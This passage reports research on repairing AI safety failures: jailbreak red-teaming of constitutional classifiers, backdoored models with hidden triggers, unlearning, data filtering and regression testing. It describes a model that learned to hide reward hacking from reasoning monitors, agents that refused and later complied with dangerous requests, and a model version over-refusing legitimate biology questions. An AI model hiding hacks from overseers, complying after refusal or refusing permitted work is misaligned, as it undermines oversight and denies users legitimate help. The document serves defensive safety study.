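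The study's two best-known results come from different versions of the system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten questions about weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

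The researchers then built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of its training, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and running costs rose by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, so they are not evidence that the version with the acceptable refusal rate can withstand such attacks.

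The human testing revealed a fault that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the output.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repaired a weakness in the design. One classifier had seen only the prompt and the other only the answer, and attackers had found ways to exploit this. The new "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the prompt. This covers a whole class of failures, but it made the safeguard 50% more expensive to run.

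To reduce computation, the researchers split the work into two stages, a light check on all traffic and a more demanding one on suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the protected model already produces. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

| System | Running cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
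|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious flaw here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found one such flaw, which took 30 hours to find. The fall in cost is clear, but the final gain in robustness is uncertain, because testers would have found one flaw or none about half the time in a system only as robust as the two-stage version.

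The result also depends on who attacks. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Some successful attacks also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. A recurrence may therefore do less harm than the original failure, though the wide gap between the two results suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

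The 0.05% refusal rate includes requests that deserved blocking, so the rate of false refusals across all traffic is lower. But most people never ask about dangerous chemicals, so the average is a poor guide to how often those who do are wrongly refused. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemistry student could be refused far more often than average, and tests on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, like those in PatchBench, would measure how often.

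### Attackers who adapt, and repeated rounds of repair

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero.

Some developers now seek this kind of test before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), each tested several versions of the constitutional classifiers before the company deployed them. The law firm Burges Salmon,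 summarising the companies' accounts, says the findings led Anthropic to change the system's architecture as well as individual filters.

CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's assistant for carrying out tasks online, that could let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. The exploit relied partly on conventional software flaws, which may explain why the repair was quick.

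In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the British institute's red team, described the results of two years of finding, reporting and helping to fix jailbreaks. The team broke one model in about ten minutes but needed over seven hours to break another released six months later. The first attack was public and the team already knew it, so at least part of the improvement probably came from fixing a publicly known failure.

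The gains were also narrow. On one model, the team needed about five hours to obtain help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to companies' targeted investment. He also found that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. A developer that reports results only for its best-defended subject may give readers a false impression of the rest. Models with downloadable weights improved much less, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

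The team has broken every model it has tested, and it improves its methods whenever the defences improve. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The earlier test took seven hours, but the subjects and models may differ too much for the two figures to show a trend. Both figures show that repeated repair can raise the time needed to break a model from minutes to hours, at least in the areas where companies make the effort.

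### What a successful test allows a developer to claim

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, yet researchers consistently find new ones. Both can be true because it is much easier to show that a reported prompt no longer works than to show that no similar prompt will work.

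If the household chatbot passes enough repeated tests of the reported question at its normal settings, its developer can claim to have fixed the chatbot's answers to that question, but not to variants such as the limerick.

A developer that claims to have repaired the failure class needs to test variants that were not used to build the patch, and report how often they succeed before and after it is applied. PatchBench and *Rapid Response* come close to this, and their results support claims about the types of variant they contain. The developer also needs to report how many similar but harmless inputs the patch blocks.

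To claim that a defence holds against adversaries who adapt, a developer needs it tested by skilled people who know about the defence, have a reason to beat it and can keep trying. Even then, the developer can only report how much work an attack took. Testers of Anthropic's production classifiers found one serious flaw in 1,736 hours. This supports such a claim better than the prefix patch's 0% result, which came from attacks that were not designed to beat the patch. The classifier result applies only to attackers of similar skill, and a new attack method could make it out of date.

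The standard for an adequate repair depends on the failure. For the bathroom-cleaner question, a repair that covers ordinary rewordings may be enough. A repair for a jailbreak that gets the model to help with weapons has to withstand people who will study the repair and try again.

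## Experiments on retraining and on removing a capability

A patch works only where the developer has installed it. When a developer changes the model's weights instead, the repair reaches every product that runs the new version, so one round of training could fix both the household chatbot's website and its kitchen speaker. But training is harder to target than a filter. It can suppress a symptom without fixing the cause, and it can disrupt other behaviour, as happened with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

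### Fine-tuning on failing examples

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Engineers typically take four steps to repair a known failure.

1. They collect prompts that produce the failure and write a better answer to each.
2. They add ordinary prompts with good answers, so that the model keeps the abilities it already has.
3. They adjust the weights to make the better answers more likely.
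4. They test the new version on ordinary tasks and on failing prompts that they kept out of the training.

Retraining can only repair a failure as broadly as its examples cover it. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied a failure whose cause the obvious retraining examples miss altogether. An attacker slips poisoned examples into the data that a company uses for fine-tuning. The resulting model refuses harmful requests as usual unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, called a trigger. This hidden weakness is called a backdoor. In most of the experiments, the trigger was "Current year: 2026", which looks innocent.

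Suppose a prompt that happens to contain the trigger gets the model to explain how to hunt endangered jaguars, and a user reports it. The developer trains the model to refuse requests about hunting jaguars, and the reported prompt stops working. But the trigger, which nobody at the company knows about, still makes the model comply with other harmful requests.

Gao and colleagues' repair starts from a single reported prompt and answer. The developer needs the model's weights but not the poisoned data.

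1. Calculate how unlikely the model finds the reported answer *r* after the prompt *x*. This is the loss, *L* = −log *P*(*r* | *x*).
2. Score each token in the prompt by how strongly it affects that loss. If *eᵢ* is the list of numbers that represents token *i*, the score is *Sᵢ* = ‖∂*L*/∂*eᵢ*‖. A high score means that a slight change to the token would make the unsafe answer much more or less likely.
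3. Split the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and treat the high-scoring group as the suspected trigger.
4. Insert the suspected trigger at random places in 150 other harmful requests, and train the model to refuse these requests both with and without it.
5. During the same training, penalise any change in the model's behaviour on 150 harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger.

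The main experiments tested five kinds of backdoor planted in Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and repeated the test for four everyday tasks. Before any repair, 91% to 99% of harmful requests with the trigger succeeded. The figure was still 78% to 99% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0% to 5% after Patcher. The table shows what each part of the method contributed when the task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. The ranges cover the five backdoors.

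| Repair | Harmful requests with the trigger that succeeded | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95–99% | 94–95% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92–97% | 90–94% |
| Patcher without the trigger examples | 88–96% | 92–93% |
| Patcher without the penalty on other changes | 1–5% | 49% |
| Full Patcher | 0–1% | 92–94% |

Training the model to refuse 150 harmful requests had almost no effect on the backdoor when none of the requests contained the trigger. Leaving out the penalty removed the backdoor but left the model no better than chance at judging film reviews.

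Finding the cause of a failure isn't enough to fix it. When Gao and colleagues gave an older repair method the exact trigger, 10% to 32% of the harmful requests still succeeded. In another test, the attacker planted two triggers, and the researchers had to run their own repair twice because one round might find only the stronger trigger. A developer who stopped after one round could confirm that the repair worked and still see the failure return through the second trigger.

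The repair took only 1,369 seconds, or about 23 minutes, on a model with 32 billion parameters. But a planted trigger is an unusually easy cause to find, because the attacker trained the model to respond to one particular phrase. The household chatbot's advice about bathroom cleaners probably doesn't depend on such a phrase. Fixing ordinary failures also requires training on examples that contain the cause, which for the chatbot might mean questions about many dangerous mixtures rather than rewordings of one question.

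### When training hides the failure

Developers can also repair behaviour by changing the rewards in reinforcement learning. This goes wrong if the penalty falls on a sign of the failure instead of the failure itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes such an accident in which the failure was reward hacking, where a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

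Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch problems. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, quotes the results. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

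These figures allow a rough estimate of how much hacking became hidden. If the model committed 100 hacks at the start and the number grew in line with the signs of hacking, it would have committed 126 later. About 11 of the first 100 would have been silent, compared with about 46 of the 126. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while a developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

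Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model in that run kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is fair evidence that the penalty caused the silence. These were small runs that were not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

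*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same problem elsewhere. It shows that when penalties depend on an imperfect monitor, training can favour violations that the monitor misses. A developer that has trained against a particular detector therefore needs other evidence that the repair worked. For reward hacking, that evidence could come from people inspecting the finished programs, whatever the accompanying reasoning contains.

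### Unlearning

Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves a model's knowledge in place. In unlearning, engineers try to remove specific knowledge by training a finished model further until it no longer produces that material.

1. They assemble a "forget set" of text that represents the unwanted knowledge and a "retain set" that represents what the model should keep.
2. They adjust the weights to make the forget set less likely, which reverses normal training.
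3. They limit how far each adjustment changes the model's output on the retain set.
4. They test the model on questions about both kinds of material.

The engineers look for weights *θ* that maximise *F*(*θ*) − *γD*(*θ*), where *F* is the model's error on the forget set, *D* is how far its output on the retain set has moved from the original, and *γ* sets how much *D* counts.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, estimate which changes to the weights would disturb material the model should retain, and make those changes smaller. When they tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, its score on multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on the general MMLU test fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%.

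As with the activation patches, the general score does not show damage to related subjects. When the researchers looked for the answers that had changed most, they found the model sometimes produced gibberish on virology, genetics and cell biology. A competing method had made the same model respond to simple computer programs with irrelevant remarks.

A low score also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Several experiments in 2026 trained models a little further after unlearning and checked whether the material returned:

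- *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used a version of Llama 2 that had learned facts about invented authors. After standard unlearning methods, the model recovered the facts rapidly when it saw them again. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but not as much as retraining a model without the facts.
- *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that scored 0.97 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. Both methods lost ground after the researchers passed the forgotten material through the model once more. The models had 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.
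- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten content can return even when the new training data is harmless and does not contain it.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers one explanation for why unlearned knowledge returns. Most unlearning methods mainly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to weaker patterns last longer, and in tests on biology and cybersecurity, less knowledge returned after unlearning with a method that targets them. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also cites evidence that current methods suppress a model's output without removing the underlying knowledge.

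The invented authors are a convenient test because researchers know exactly what the model learned and when. The results are less certain to hold for knowledge that a model picked up from thousands of documents during pre-training. The result on harmless data still matters for any developer that updates its models, because an unlearned failure can return without anyone attacking the model. A routine round of training for a friendlier tone might be enough to bring it back.

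A developer that controls the weights has a partial remedy. McKinney and colleagues saved the difference between the weights before and after unlearning, then added it to a version of the model that had undergone further training:

*θ*(repaired) = *θ*(updated) + [*θ*(unlearned) − *θ*(original)]

Further training weakened the unlearning, but adding the saved difference often restored it, more successfully than with rival methods. A developer could repeat this with little compute after each update, but would have to test the result each time because the researchers don't guarantee that the transfer will work.

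### Filtering the data before training

Data filtering removes documents before pre-training starts, so that the model never learns what they contain and further training has nothing to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biological knowledge that could stand in for dangerous information.

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject.
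2. A program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. It let through about 92% of the pre-training documents without further checks.
3. In one version of the pipeline, a classifier read the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The strictest version dropped every flagged document.
4. The researchers trained new models from scratch on the remaining data.

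The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. On questions with no list of answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the unwanted subject. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Filtering differed most from other methods in how long its effect lasted. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the leading alternative, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

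O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred could run more. They expect the supply of good training text to be the greater obstacle. Their models were also small, and they stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the standard test of weapons-related biology, so the result may not hold for much more capable models.

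The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might after a web search. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the combinations held up when a model was both trained further and given the information in its prompt. Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise facts from a few documents, so removing documents doesn't prevent it. By that reasoning, filtering would be a poor repair for the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

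Later work has tried to make removal during training more precise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies reliance on accurate labelling as the critical weakness of filtering, because a filter cannot remove harmful documents that nobody has recognised. It favours steering dangerous knowledge into a designated part of the model's weights during training, so that engineers can delete that part afterwards. In earlier tests, this approach worked even when only half of the harmful examples were labelled. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens to avoid the opposite error, discarding a useful document because of a few bad sentences.

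Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression, periodically training the model against the unwanted material during pre-training. They tested this on medical knowledge. Restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as much further training text as after filtering alone, though the model was small, at 1 billion parameters.

All these methods fix only the next model. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a product already on sale would have to pre-train a replacement and would need some other protection in the meantime.

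### Choosing between a patch and retraining

| Consideration | Reasons to patch | Reasons to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | People may come to harm before a new version is ready | One answer that slips past a patch could be disastrous |
| Breadth of the class | The failure has a recognisable subject or form | The failure takes many forms or affects many products |
| Time | A patch can go live within hours or days | Fine-tuning can wait weeks, and pre-training months |
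| Cost | Little work at the start, though a classifier adds to the cost of every request | Expensive at the start, but little or no extra cost per request |
| Side effects | Engineers can measure false refusals and withdraw the patch | The patch blocks too many harmless requests |
| Public weights | The developer runs the model on its own servers | The developer has not yet released the weights |

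A severe failure usually calls for both a patch and retraining, with the patch first. The patch can stay in place after retraining, in case the training missed something. The developer also has to test the retrained model with the patch switched off, because otherwise a good result may come entirely from the patch.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer loses most of these options, because it cannot recall the copies and anyone who runs one can leave out the filters or train away the refusals. The developer can still publish a corrected version and notify the companies that use the old one. How much this helps depends on who is at risk. A company whose customers receive dangerous cleaning advice has good reason to install the correction, but someone seeking help with a weapon will keep the old copy. To prevent that kind of misuse, the developer has to make lasting changes, such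 as filtering the training data, before release.

One bad answer from the household chatbot could injure or kill someone, so the developer can't wait for a new model. On the first day, the developer adds a classifier to both the website and the kitchen speaker to block answers that recommend dangerous mixtures. The engineers check that the chatbot still answers "Which cleaning products should I never mix?"

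The model may also be wrong about products the report didn't mention, so over the next few weeks the developer fine-tunes it on questions about many combinations, in plain language and as limericks, along with harmless questions about cleaning. The developer then tests the new version without the classifier on combinations left out of the training, and checks its answers on unrelated subjects. If the failure rate falls but remains above zero, the developer keeps the classifier.

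Unlearning and filtering would be the wrong repairs here, even though they remove a capability most thoroughly. The chatbot can't warn people unless it knows which products react with each other, and a model without this knowledge might recommend the mixture more often. The decision would be different for a model that gave detailed help with a biological weapon. Few users need that knowledge, and a single leak could be catastrophic. A developer planning to publish the weights would have good reason to delay the release and train a filtered model instead.

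## Regression testing: checking that a repaired failure stays repaired

A repair that works at release can stop working months later because the developer changed something else. Software engineers guard against this with regression tests. When they fix a bug, they write a short program that repeats the steps that caused it and checks for the right result. They rerun this test, along with all the earlier ones, whenever someone changes the code. If a test fails, they normally hold back the change until they have found the cause.

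Without such a test, an old flaw can come back unnoticed. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero security team, traced one such flaw in Apple's Safari browser. Engineers fixed it in 2013 but accidentally reintroduced it in 2016, and by 2022 attackers were exploiting it.

### How often fixed software flaws return

*Okara* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 100 Android apps that failed to check properly which server they were talking to, a flaw that lets someone on the same network intercept an app's traffic. The study tested about one version of each app per quarter over five years, 1,720 versions in all, and reports that the flaw returned after a fix "in 39% of cases".

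The study doesn't define a case. It reports that only 13% of the 100 apps ever fixed the flaw, so the figure might mean about five of those 13 apps. But the 100 apps had 61 returns in total, an average of 0.61 each, and none had more than four, so 13 apps could account for at most 52. More likely, 39 of the 100 apps lost a fix at least once and the 13% counts something narrower, such as apps that stayed fixed. Some of the returns may also be errors. In trials, the detection tool found between 58% and 90% of the apps known to be vulnerable, depending on its settings, so a version that seemed clean may still have had the flaw.

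Project Zero counts recurrences among zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. In a review of the first half of 2022, Stone (2022) found that at least nine of 18 zero-days were variants of already patched flaws. In two of the nine, the earlier patch had regressed. For the full year, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days (41%), compared with 25% in 2020. One reason it gives is that software makers often block only the reported attack route and leave the underlying flaw in place. Better detection of variants may also have raised the count.

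These counts show where exploited flaws come from, but they don't measure how often patches fail, since most patched flaws may never return. Neither they nor the Android figure can be used to predict a recurrence rate for language models. They do show that known flaws return even in ordinary software, where engineers can read the faulty code and a test usually gives the same result every time.

### What changes with a language model

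An ordinary regression test compares a program's output with the expected output. Because a language model's answers vary, a tester has to check whether each one breaks a rule (for the household chatbot, whether it recommends the poisonous mixture) and count how often this happens. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a suite of such tests that includes failures users or testers have already observed and runs again whenever the model, its instructions or its source documents change.

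The effects of a change are also harder to contain in a model than in ordinary software. An engineer who edits one part of a program can often work out which other parts depend on it. A round of training can adjust all of a model's weights, so it may disturb any earlier repair, much as OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o made it sycophantic.

A repaired failure can return even when a model's overall score improves. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive models on judging whether documents were relevant to a search. Newer versions got some items wrong that older ones had right, even when their overall accuracy had improved. Going back to an older version could cause more regressions than the upgrade had, so a developer that withdraws a faulty release also needs to test the version it brings back.

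Changes other than a new model also call for regression testing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists several that can alter a product's behaviour, including new system prompts, classifiers, tools and rules for routing requests between models. Developers can make these changes without announcing them or changing the model's name, so companies that build products on another company's model need their own tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that these companies group their tests by type of risk and block any update that fails. In the paper's exploratory trials, targeted tests found regressions that overall scores had missed.

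### A test suite for one known failure

A suite for the household chatbot could have six parts.

| Part | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | The reported question, word for word, many times | The same instance has returned |
| Held-out variants | Limericks, misspellings and other dangerous pairs of products that the engineers did not use in the repair | The repair covers only the examples behind it |
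| Other languages | The question in Turkish or Hindi | The repair works only in English |
| Other product surfaces | The kitchen speaker, or a photograph of the two bottles | One product or type of input lacks the repair |
| Long conversations | The user insists after a refusal, or asks after twenty messages about cleaning | The chatbot refuses at first and then gives way |
| Harmless near-neighbours | "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" | The repair causes false refusals |

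Tests that ask a single question miss failures that appear later in a conversation, such as a model carrying out a request it first refused. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) gave AI agents long tasks and measured how often they refused a dangerous request but later carried it out. This happened after 8% of refusals by Claude Opus 4.6, 47% by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% by Mistral Large 3.

Harmless prompts can reveal a regression that harmful ones cannot. *RefusalBench* (2026) put the same 141 biology prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all 23 would go the same way about once in four million times. The new version was no better at catching harmful requests, so the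 extra refusals affected legitimate research questions.

### Who should hold the hidden tests

A regression suite is a sample from a much larger failure class. If the chatbot avoids giving the dangerous recipe on 200 variants that nobody used in the repair, it will probably avoid giving it on similar variants too. Once engineers train the model on those 200, a higher score may mean only that the model has learned them, and the tester can no longer use it to predict how the model will handle a variant outside the suite, such as a request written as a new limerick.

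This can happen without any intention to cheat. An engineer who sees that the chatbot fails on limericks will add some limericks to the next round of training. Even if the engineer sees only the total score, trying twenty repairs and keeping the highest-scoring one will favour repairs that happen to fit the test suite.

A developer can split the regression test suite into two parts. The engineers use one part freely while they work on the repair. A separate team keeps the other part hidden from them and runs it only on release candidates. When a hidden test fails, that team gives it to the engineers and writes a new one to replace it.

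For severe failures, it is better for an outside organisation to hold the tests, because a team inside the company may come under pressure to approve a release. Abraham and Bucknall suggest letting qualified outsiders hold private tests and changing the tests regularly, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which already tests models before release, could do this. The prompts would still pass through the developer's servers during a test, so the developer would have to agree not to store them or use them for training.

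Independent researchers often lack such an agreement. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. The two propose legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the chatbot's developer runs 300 trials and sees no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the developer can rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower rates. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

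Comparing two versions takes more trials, because both results vary by chance. Suppose the old version fails 1% of the time and the developer wants to notice if the new one fails 3% of the time. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of trials for each version is then:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97] / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

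To tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one, with a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer would need about 2,300 trials per version. A developer that tests each version 50 times could easily miss a tripling of the failure rate.

At a 1% success rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. A product could pass the 300-trial test and still fail for most people who keep trying for an afternoon. The chance is higher for attackers who learn from each refusal and lower for those who repeat a prompt that the model always refuses.

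These calculations assume independent trials, but the trials in a test suite often aren't independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 15 prompts with 20 attempts each, and every prompt in the class either always works or never does. Twenty attempts at a prompt then provide no more information than one. The suite amounts to 15 trials, and the share of dangerous prompts in the whole class could be as high as 18%. To learn about variants, a tester should add prompts before adding repetitions. Repetitions are useful for testing the prompt in the original report, because the developer needs to know how often it fails.

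Testers usually have another model judge the answers, and its mistakes can introduce larger errors than chance does. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as dangerous, a perfect repair will appear to fail 1% of the time. The choice of judge also affects the result. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five leading models examine the same 6,840 suspected jailbreaks, and the share each confirmed ranged from 20% to 66.5%. A developer should therefore use the same judge for both versions and have people read every apparent failure, along with a sample of the passes.

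False alarms also increase as the list of known failures grows. A developer that compares 200 known failures between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about ten to show a change by chance. It can retest those ten with new trials before deciding whether to delay the release.

### Why a suite goes out of date

Attackers change their methods, so a repair can become less effective in practice while its test results stay the same. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless queries from real users, all from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where people voted for the prompts that worked. The researchers sampled popular and rising prompts from it for each day. The data therefore show which jailbreaks people recommended, not how often anyone used them.

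In one study, the share of jailbreaks missed by a detector trained only on first-month prompts rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The detector hadn't changed, so it would still have passed a test suite made from first-month prompts.

Weekly retraining solved most of the problem. The detector labelled each week's new prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it on those labels. At a threshold where one harmless query in a thousand triggered a false alarm, the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period fell from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct human labels did no better.

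This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually and the detector started with a month of data. When it started with only a week of data, it could not reach the same low false-alarm rate. With a week of initial data and monthly retraining, it did barely better than a detector that was never updated. The detector also caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods that were absent from its training data.

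The researchers built a second system for such attacks. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request with ten others and checks whether these get harmful answers too. This caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. Each attack it finds could go into both the detector's training data and, in a different form, the regression suite. But the study covered only single messages from people who weren't trying to evade the detector, so the detector's performance would probably decline faster against a determined attacker.

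A new model can also make an old test suite less informative. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to find out whether the same prompts would defeat each of them. They pre-trained three models on each of 25 datasets, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. Each of the 150 final models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

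Repeating only the safety training hardly changed which prompts worked. Results from models that shared a pre-training run had a correlation of 0.984, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, compared with 0.811 for models from different pre-training runs on the same data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pre-training run and 27% of pairs that did not.

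An old test suite is still worth running on a newly pre-trained model. In one study, the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another pre-training run. But the new model is likely to have other weaknesses, so its developer should also look for new jailbreaks in each known class. The largest models in the study had 1 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the pattern is equally strong in commercial models, which are far larger.

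### Old tests on new models

Two studies each ran a fixed set of harmful requests on successive commercial models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used 726 prompts written by professional red-teamers, half of them with images, and had people rate the answers. Franco (2026) ran two automated attack methods on 7,826 requests.

| Study | Earlier model | Later model | Attack success rate |
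|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% → 27% |
| Ford and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% |
| Ford and colleagues | Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% |
| Ford and colleagues | Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% |
| Franco | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | 5.76% → 2.72% |
| Franco | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.72% → 8.19% |

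The averages hide changes in opposite directions. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the success rate of attacks fell from 30% to 26% for text prompts but rose from 9% to 27% for prompts that included images. A test suite without images would have recorded an improvement. Persuasive rewording worked on Claude Fable 5.1 7.63% of the time, compared with 0.42% for Fable 5. But under the other method, harmful answers on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. If Anthropic had been working on child safety, a test of that repair would have shown an improvement and missed the new weakness to persuasive rewording.

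Neither study isolates the effect of the new model. Ford and colleagues used 17 raters for the earlier models and 12 for the later ones, and a stricter second group could account for some of the increase. Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may have made them stronger. Fable 5 also left many more prompts unanswered than Fable 5.1 did. Among answered prompts, one attack method succeeded at similar rates on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (9.7% and 12.1%), but persuasive rewording still succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 (0.7% and 9.5%). That part of the regression is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

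Other results suggest more progress or more stability. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally worked less well on newer models. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that model families behaved consistently across generations on a set of prompts about toxic language. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the compliance rate on harmful requests stayed below 0.12%.

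These findings can be compatible. Developers have had time to train against published methods, so those should succeed less often, whereas Ford and colleagues wrote new prompts and Franco's attacks produced new wordings for each model. If this explains the difference, scores on a suite of only famous old jailbreaks will improve steadily whether or not a new model is harder to break. A developer needs to test with both old and new prompts and should report the results separately.

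### What developers disclose about retesting

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and risks. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents of nine developers:

- Six published safety comparisons between versions, and six documented substantial new testing for major releases.
- Two pointed out safety-relevant changes in their release notes.
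- None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system they were using was the one in the safety tests.

Some of the comparisons are detailed. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports changes in refusal rates and safety scores since Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which is more than 200 pages long, compares the model with earlier versions of Opus. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 corrects an error in the company's earlier reporting.

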